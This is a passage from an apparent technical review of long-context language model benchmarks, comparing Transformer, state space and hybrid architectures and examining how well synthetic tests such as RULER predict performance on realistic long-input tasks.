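*LongBench v2* can't show how length alone affects performance, because its short and long inputs contain different mixtures of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.2% on the short inputs, 56.3% on the medium ones and 71.0% on the longest.

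*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a balanced design, with five questions for each combination of 25 tasks, two languages and six lengths from 8K to 256K tokens, or 1,500 questions in total. Each task is labeled by whether the answer depends on the whole document or on one part of it. Language models drafted the questions and answers from real documents, and people checked them. In an audit of 300 questions, 97.3% of the answers were fully correct.

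A question is assigned the "extreme" difficulty level if at most one of five top models answers it correctly. The same five models also drafted the questions. Their low scores on extreme questions are therefore partly a result of how the level is defined.

Chen and colleagues tested 46 models and found that their effective context lengths were typically shorter than claimed. Training for long inputs helped more than adding parameters. Writing out the reasoning helped mainly models trained to do so.

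### Which tests still separate current models

The plain needle-in-a-haystack test is saturated. Nearly all the models in the RULER study were already almost perfect on it in 2024. RULER itself still separates small models, but the best models have little room to improve on inputs up to 128K tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4% at that length in 2024.

Scores on *LongBench v2* have risen quickly. The best model scored 57.7% in the first results. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the official leaderboard, whose newest entries date from July 2025, with 63.3%. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists a best score of 82.36%. The official leaderboard therefore seems badly out of date, although Wizwand's figures can come from different test settings.

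The 2026 Qwen scores show that NoLiMa is far from saturated for small models. These scores are poor evidence about the strongest models, which are much larger and use more computation per answer. The clearest recent failure among the strongest models is on the harder levels of StateBench, where even GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 fell to chance-level accuracy on long inputs.

Newer tests make similar demands. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) cites two of them. In OpenAI's MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must return the reply to a particular one. In GraphWalks, the connections of a network fill the input, and the model must identify which points can be reached by following them.

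### State space and recurrent models on long inputs

A recurrent model can read an input of any length without needing more memory, so some developers expected such models to handle very long texts well. Huang (2025) tested this in *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?*, a paper presented at the COLING conference on computational linguistics. The paper reports results for eight models with 2 to 3 billion weights on RULER, at lengths from 1K to 16K. The table gives average scores for six of them, omitting the versions of RecurrentGemma and Sheared-LLaMA that were not trained to follow instructions.

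| Model | Type | Training length | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | State space | 2K | 38.5 | 32.9 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Mamba-2 with attention | Hybrid | 2K | 39.1 | 30.4 | 12.9 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Transformer++ | Transformer | 2K | 46.6 | 36.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RecurrentGemma | Recurrent, with local attention | 2K | 85.6 | 79.5 | 44.3 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
| Sheared-LLaMA | Transformer | 4K | 86.2 | 77.5 | 74.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
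| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 4K | 68.1 | 55.3 | 37.5 | 23.7 | 13.8 |

Every model got worse beyond its training length. The Transformers' scores dropped sharply as soon as they passed that length, while the recurrent and hybrid models declined more gradually, but none of them scored above 15% at 16K. The first three models are the fairest to compare because they have the same number of weights and learned from the same data. Within the training length, the Transformer was slightly ahead of the other two. But all three were weak even at 1K, so their scores reflect general ability as well as memory.

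The type of filler had a large effect. At 4K tokens, twice its training length, Mamba-2 found a number at the start of the text in 80.4% of cases when the filler was the same few sentences repeated, but in none when the filler was essays. Repeated sentences are easy to compress or ignore, so a score on repetitive filler can greatly overstate how much varied text a recurrent model can handle.

RWKV-6 retained one fact much more reliably than many. It found a single needle among repeated sentences every time at lengths up to 8K tokens. When the haystack consisted entirely of other needles, it scored 20.4% at 1K and 4.0% at 2K, while Sheared-LLaMA without instruction training scored 95.2% and 86.8%. Both lengths are within RWKV-6's training range, so extending the context did not cause this failure. The result is consistent with the difficulty fixed-state models have with exact recall.

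Huang also concludes that all the models have more trouble with information in the middle of the input. His figures support this for Mamba-2 and Transformer++, but RecurrentGemma and Sheared-LLaMA found the needle at least 98% of the time at every position within their training length. At twice that length, RecurrentGemma without instruction training found almost every needle in the second half of the input and none in the first. Its attention layers reach only about 2,000 tokens back, so it may have used those layers rather than its recurrent state to find the needles.

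Tests of small models at lengths up to 16K don't show what larger models could do. Hsieh and colleagues also found that RWKV and Mamba scored far below the Transformer Llama 2 on RULER, but their Mamba model had 2.8 billion weights and their Llama 2 model had 7 billion. Large hybrid models have done much better. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) reports an effective length of 256K on RULER for two models that combine Mamba and attention layers, the longest of any model in its comparison. Its developers ran the test themselves and could not reproduce Gemini 1.5 Pro's published RULER scores.

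## Whether benchmark scores predict performance on real tasks

A score on the Long Range Arena or RULER is useful to a designer mainly if it indicates how well a model will do on real inputs, such as recordings, contracts or books. How well a benchmark predicts this is called its predictive validity. The clearest evidence would come from training several architectures of the same size on the same data for the same time, scoring each on the benchmark and the target task, and comparing the two rankings. Few studies do all of this. Some compare only two or three architectures, and others compare published models that differ in size, data and training as well as design.

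### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, tested 59 language models on synthetic recall and on six kinds of practical task, with inputs of up to 128K tokens. The table takes five of those models to illustrate the calculation. It compares their recall scores at 128K with their scores for answering questions about books and film scripts:

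| Model | Recall | Rank | Long documents | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9 | 1 | 59.3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| ProLong | 98.8 | 2 | 43.9 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2 | 3 | 43.2 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0 | 4 | 59.6 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 14.6 | 5 | 22.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 12, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × 12 / (5 × 24) = 0.4. This is weak evidence of a relationship, because 31 of the 120 possible orders of five models give 0.4 or more, so a random order would do so about 26% of the time.

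The ordinary correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, is 0.84 for the same five models, mostly because Mistral-Nemo scores far below the others on both tests. The rank correlation for the other four is −0.2. The choice of models can therefore change a coefficient greatly, and including a few weak models can make a test look like a good predictor.

### Speech and forecasting

The Arena's image tasks feed a model thousands of raw pixel values, so their scores are most likely to carry over to other raw signals. Gu and colleagues tested S4 on clips of 16,000 sound samples, each containing one of ten spoken words. They also tested it on preprocessed clips, which standard audio features shorten to 161 steps. These are the accuracies of S4 and six of the models they compared it with:

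| Model | Preprocessed, 161 steps | Raw, 16,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| WaveGAN-D, a convolutional network for raw sound | – | 96.3 |
| CKConv, a long convolution | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| Performer | 80.9 | 30.8 |
| NRDE, a continuous-time model | 89.8 | 16.5 |
| ExpRNN, a recurrent network | 82.1 | 11.6 |
| Transformer | 90.8 | – |

On the short clips, S4 is slightly behind CKConv and only three points ahead of the Transformer. On the raw clips, only WaveGAN-D comes close to S4, and it has 90 times as many weights. ExpRNN scores barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

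The table has no score for an ordinary Transformer on raw speech because running one needed too much computation for a single GPU, so it is not evidence that such a model fails there. Performer is the only efficient Transformer with a score on this task. On a version with 35 words, the self-pretrained Transformer of Amos and colleagues came within about five points of S4. S4's advantage is real, as the Arena would suggest, but much smaller than the gap between S4 and Performer.

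S4 also did well at forecasting. Gu and colleagues compared it with Informer, a Transformer designed for forecasting, and several other methods. S4 was the most accurate in 40 of 50 settings. When it predicted 30 days of weather data, its mean squared error was 0.245, about a third lower than Informer's 0.359.

### Memory in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions earn rewards. Some agents also train a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, and practise on its predictions. DreamerV3, a leading agent of this kind, uses a GRU to carry information forward. In *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) replaced the GRU with a variant of S4 and called the new agent R2I.

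R2I and DreamerV3 both played Memory Maze, where an agent has to keep returning to objects and does better if it remembers the layout. An episode can last 4,000 steps. R2I did about as well as DreamerV3 in the smallest mazes and clearly better in the three larger sizes. It also beat human players in all but the largest mazes. The two agents performed similarly on Atari games and simulated robot control, which require little memory, so R2I's improvement was largely specific to memory.

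The distances were far shorter than on the Arena, though. In a simple test where the first observation determines the correct final action, DreamerV3 handled delays of up to about 30 steps. Samsami and colleagues estimate that R2I can memorise information for about 100 steps, whereas S4 learned Path-X, which has sequences of 16,384 tokens. They warn that success on long supervised tasks does not necessarily carry over to world models, because an agent starts with little data and rewards are rare. In some memory tasks, the agent learned only when the part that chose its actions received the S4 layers' internal state instead of their output.

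Older networks also do well on some memory tasks. POPGym is a collection of small games that require memory, and the best of its 13 baseline agents, all without a world model, used a GRU. R2I beat all 13 on most of the hardest memory tasks, but it also had a world model, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of S4. Comparing R2I with DreamerV3 is fairer because both agents learn from a world model. R2I did much better on some tasks, but the two performed almost equally well on a card-matching game.

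These results suggest that Arena scores are a plausible guide to performance on sound, sensor data and some control problems. However, none of them is a correlation between Arena scores and performance on those tasks, and each comes from comparing one type of state space model with a few alternatives.

### Language models trained on the same data

S4 scored 32 points higher than the 2020 Transformer on the Long Range Arena, but from the start this lead did not carry over to language modeling. Gu and colleagues replaced the attention layers in a strong Transformer language model with S4, keeping almost the same number of weights. The S4 version had a perplexity of 20.95 on WikiText-103, slightly worse than the Transformer's 20.51, although it generated text 60 times as fast.

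Smaller comparisons from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results. Lim and Yoon's Naju beat Mamba-2 on both the Arena and text. Yu and Erichson compared S4D, Mamba and B2S6, and the rank correlation between Arena and text results was only 0.5. With three models, half of all possible orders would give a correlation at least that high.

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) ran the largest controlled comparison, in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a Transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion weights, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then trained the Transformer and Mamba-2 designs again on 3.5 trillion tokens. They trained all the models on sequences of 4,096 tokens.

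After the shorter training, the two state space models matched the Transformer on five common language tests but were far behind on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers. With five worked examples in the prompt, the Transformer scored 46.3% on MMLU and Mamba-2 scored 29.2%. When the researchers removed the list of answers and instead compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of each answer, the Transformer scored 39.2% and Mamba-2 scored 38.2%. Mamba-2 therefore had about as much of the tested knowledge as the Transformer, but was worse at matching an answer in the list to its letter. Training on 3.5 trillion tokens shrank the gap on the standard version from 17 points to 1.4.

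Longer training did not fix Mamba-2's exact recall. On the phone-book test that Jelassi and colleagues introduced, the Transformer was almost perfect up to its full training length. Mamba-2 made mistakes on phone books longer than about 500 tokens after the shorter training and about 1,000 after the longer training, both well below its training length of 4,096 tokens. The Arena, where state space models lead, would not have revealed this weakness.

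### Hybrid models on long inputs

Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, four attention layers, and 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In small trial models, the loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention layers. They expected the hybrid to generate text up to eight times as fast as the Transformer on long inputs.

They then extended the Transformer and the hybrid to 16K and 32K tokens with further training. The table gives average scores on 12 ordinary language tests, on RULER and on nine question-answering and classification tasks with natural long inputs. RULER inputs were as long as the training length, so only models with the same training length are comparable on it:

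| Model | Training length | Ordinary tests | RULER | Natural long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 4K | 54.7 | 52.1 | 34.3 |
| Transformer | 4K | 53.2 | 77.6 | 40.7 |
| Hybrid | 4K | 55.8 | 82.0 | 40.8 |
| Transformer | 16K | 53.8 | 62.3 | 45.2 |
| Hybrid | 16K | 56.3 | 74.2 | 44.6 |
| Transformer | 32K | 53.5 | 56.5 | 45.6 |
| Hybrid | 32K | 56.4 | 69.9 | 44.2 |

RULER scores correctly predicted that the pure Mamba-2 model would struggle with long documents, while the ordinary tests, on which it beat the Transformer, did not. But RULER poorly predicted how the Transformer and the hybrid would compare on natural tasks. At a context length of 32K, the hybrid is 13.4 points ahead on RULER but 1.4 points behind on the natural tasks.

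Almost half of the hybrid's lead over the Transformer on RULER comes from variable tracking, one of the benchmark's 13 tasks. The hybrid scored 79.9% on it and the Transformer 0.35%, which adds 6.1 points to the gap between their average scores. The Transformer tended to copy the answer from the worked example instead of following the new chain of variables, so its near-zero score is weak evidence about its memory.

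The choice of filler text can even change which model scores higher. HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs, and both RULER and LongBench, a collection of natural long-input tasks, hide those paragraphs among others. The hybrid led 38.5 to 35.0 on RULER, which takes its filler from HotpotQA itself, but the Transformer led 48.2 to 41.9 on LongBench, which uses random Wikipedia paragraphs. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that irrelevant documents sometimes interfere with the Mamba-2 layers, which must select what to keep before they process the question.

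Small score differences on the natural tasks are also uncertain. On one of them, the 4K hybrid's score ranged from 10.6 to 16.2 depending on the prompt's wording, and the Transformer's ranged from 15.3 to 17.7. The LongBench prompts had also been tuned for Transformers.

Developers have released open models of all three types. Mistral AI's Codestral Mamba, a 2024 model for writing code, uses only Mamba-2 layers, Jamba-1.5 is a hybrid, and Olmo 3 comes in both Transformer and hybrid versions. Jamba-1.5 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a Transformer, have almost the same HELMET average at 128K (46.9 and 46.5), but Jamba scores 11 points higher on questions about long documents and nine points lower on summaries. The two models also differ in size and training data, so these scores don't show that architecture caused the difference.

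### Predicting perplexity from small tasks

Poli and colleagues tested directly whether small synthetic tasks could predict how well an architecture would model language. They called their method MAD, for mechanistic architecture design, and used six tasks:

- associative recall with many queries
- the same with keys and values that span several tokens
- the same with noise tokens in between
- selective copying
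- compressing a sequence into a single token from which a small network can reconstruct it
- memorising a fixed set of pairs over the course of training

They trained 21 architectures on these tasks, each with only two blocks of layers. The models without attention all had a state of 4,096 numbers, so that none could score higher simply by storing more. Each architecture's score was its average accuracy across several sequence lengths, vocabulary sizes and amounts of training data.

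Poli and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict compute-optimal perplexity on the Pile, the lowest perplexity an architecture reaches with a fixed training budget when the designer can choose the model's size. To estimate this perplexity, they trained language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

Among improved versions of Hyena, a gated convolution, those with higher MAD scores had lower perplexity at every training budget, and the relationship was close to linear. The improvements included adding attention layers and routing each token to a few specialised subnetworks. Poli and colleagues also found that the model with the higher MAD score had lower perplexity when they compared Mamba with a hybrid of Mamba and attention, though a comparison of two architectures is weak evidence. The correlation was noisier across different families of architectures.

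The method produced useful predictions. Hybrids beat models with a single type of layer on the small tasks by an average of 8.1% in accuracy, and the new hybrid designs then reached up to 20% lower perplexity than the best existing architectures with the same amount of computation. Hyena hybrids performed best with 25% attention, compared with the 8% that Waleffe and colleagues found for Mamba.

These results are limited evidence about long-range memory because the synthetic inputs had at most 1,024 tokens and the target was average perplexity, which can hide a failure to use distant text. The ranking also depended on how the researchers divided the text. When the models predicted bytes instead of word pieces, the Transformer had a higher perplexity than Mamba, Hyena and the hybrid at every training budget. A test based on word pieces may therefore poorly predict performance on raw data,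 and vice versa.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found a similar pattern in systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model. Synthetic and human-written questions produced roughly the same ranking of search settings for a single model, but their rankings often disagreed when the language model changed. The paper suggests that the synthetic questions may favour the style of GPT-4o, which wrote them.

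### Synthetic tests against practical long-input tasks

Yen and colleagues calculated rank correlations between scores on synthetic tests and scores on practical tasks at 128K tokens for 35 models trained to follow instructions. The single-needle test had a correlation of at most 0.8 with each type of practical task, and RULER's average score had correlations below 0.85. No synthetic test had an average correlation above 0.8 across the practical tasks.

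They apply a strict standard in calling these correlations weak. If scores on both tests follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.8 means that the tests rank two randomly chosen models in the same order about 80% of the time. That is enough to separate good models from bad ones, but most of the pairs ranked differently will be models of similar quality, which are the ones a designer usually needs to compare.

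The single-needle task predicted performance on real tasks poorly, partly because most models scored either almost 100% or almost zero. A RULER task that surrounds the needle with similar ones separated the models more and predicted better. HotpotQA questions with related but unhelpful passages added were better predictors still, and scores on them had an almost linear relationship with scores on questions about novels. Yen and colleagues recommend such questions for quick tests during development because they are easy to run and hard to saturate.

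No single test can predict performance on every practical task, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. At 128K tokens, Mistral-Nemo scored 14.6% on recall and zero on ranking passages by relevance, but 84.0% on classifying short texts after reading many labelled examples, close to GPT-4o's 86.3%.

Newer synthetic tests show higher correlations. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that fills the input with invented biographies and asks about one or more of the people. The text containing the answer has the same style as the text around it, so it does not stand out. Across 12 models, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET, but only 0.559 with RULER.

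Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, built five synthetic tests and compared 11 open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The target was the average of three benchmarks that use realistic documents, including *LongBench v2*. The table also gives their results for two existing synthetic tests:

| Synthetic test | Rank correlation with realistic tasks |
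|---|---|
| Finding planted items | 0.95 |
| Ignoring similar distractors | 0.94 |
| Calculating from planted values | 0.94 |
| Combining several sources | 0.91 |
| Logical relations between documents | 0.77 |
| GSM-Infinite, an existing test | 0.70 |
| Oolong-synth, an existing test | 0.17 |

The spread from 0.17 to 0.95 is too wide to judge synthetic tests as a single group. There is not yet evidence here that the new tests would work as well on other models.

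### Other explanations for a high correlation

All the models in Xiao and colleagues' results table are Qwen models or models built from them, and they vary far more in size and training than in architecture. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the score for finding planted items rises from 16.5% at 7 billion weights to 27.8% at 14 billion and 37.0% at 32 billion. Ranking the models by size alone might therefore also have predicted performance on the realistic tasks well. Four of the five new tests correlate almost equally with the target, as one would expect if they mostly measured a shared general ability.

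General ability can create a high correlation between tests that have nothing else in common. If each of two tests has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A partial correlation removes this effect:

r = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Here x is the proxy test, y is the target and z is general ability. If x and y have a correlation of 0.85, the formula gives 0.04 / 0.19, or about 0.21. In this invented example, the proxy test adds little information beyond an ordinary short test.

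Other problems make the correlation between benchmark scores and real-task performance too low. In *CoPE* (2026), which compares ways of encoding position, every method was almost perfect on RULER's needle tasks from 8K to 64K tokens, but the methods differed clearly on realistic tasks. When every method scores near the maximum, a test can't predict such differences, even if it measures a necessary ability.

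The score on the real task may also be unreliable. Many older benchmarks grade a summary by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) found that such measures often agree poorly with human judgment. On summaries of legal documents at 128K tokens, Yen and colleagues measured overlap scores of 23.8 for GPT-4o and 24.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. When a language model checked the individual claims instead, the scores were 53.5 and 38.8. A good memory test would seem useless if researchers compared it only with the overlap scores.

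Testing models directly on practical tasks avoids having to predict their performance from benchmark scores, but it takes more resources. *CAB* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach as an alternative to the Arena. It compares nine efficient forms of attention across seven real-world tasks and eight networks. Some of the tasks require the model to generate its output token by token, which the Arena leaves out.

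### Using a test to find a defect

A test can be useful even if it doesn't rank finished models correctly. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) states that failures on synthetic long-context tests are easy to interpret, but that these tests don't predict practical performance. The researchers used a custom diagnostic test while designing their method, then reported results on RULER and LongBench.

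In the phone-book test, Waleffe and colleagues found that wrong answers from Mamba and Mamba-2 often had several correct digits in the right places. The models had stored something about each entry, but too imprecisely to reproduce the number. When the researchers gave the name to look up before the phone book, so that a model could in principle ignore every other entry, accuracy improved but still fell before the phone book reached the training length. Selecting what to store was therefore only part of the problem.

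*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) investigates the same failure in NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, mostly with phone books of 150 entries. One version of the test puts the word "target" before the relevant entry. This adds at most two tokens, so a difference in accuracy would have to come from how the model selects or retrieves the entry.

Repairing a defect that a benchmark exposes, then measuring performance on other tasks, gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Waleffe and colleagues added four attention layers to Mamba-2 and trained the hybrid on the same data. The hybrid could do the phone-book task, and it averaged 40.8 on natural long inputs, compared with 34.3 for Mamba-2. It differed in other ways too, including its feed-forward layers, but the improvement is what one would expect given Mamba-2's failure on the recall test. Xiao and colleagues instead trained a 32-billion-parameter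 model on about 4,000 synthetic examples of their five skills, and its average on six long-context benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 54.0%.

Passing a recall test is weaker evidence about performance on real tasks than failing one, because a model can recall the relevant text and still answer badly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) lengthened the inputs to short problems in mathematics, question answering and coding. The evidence was at the beginning, where models usually find it most easily, and the question was at the end. All five models tested did substantially worse on the longer inputs, even when they could repeat the evidence word for word.
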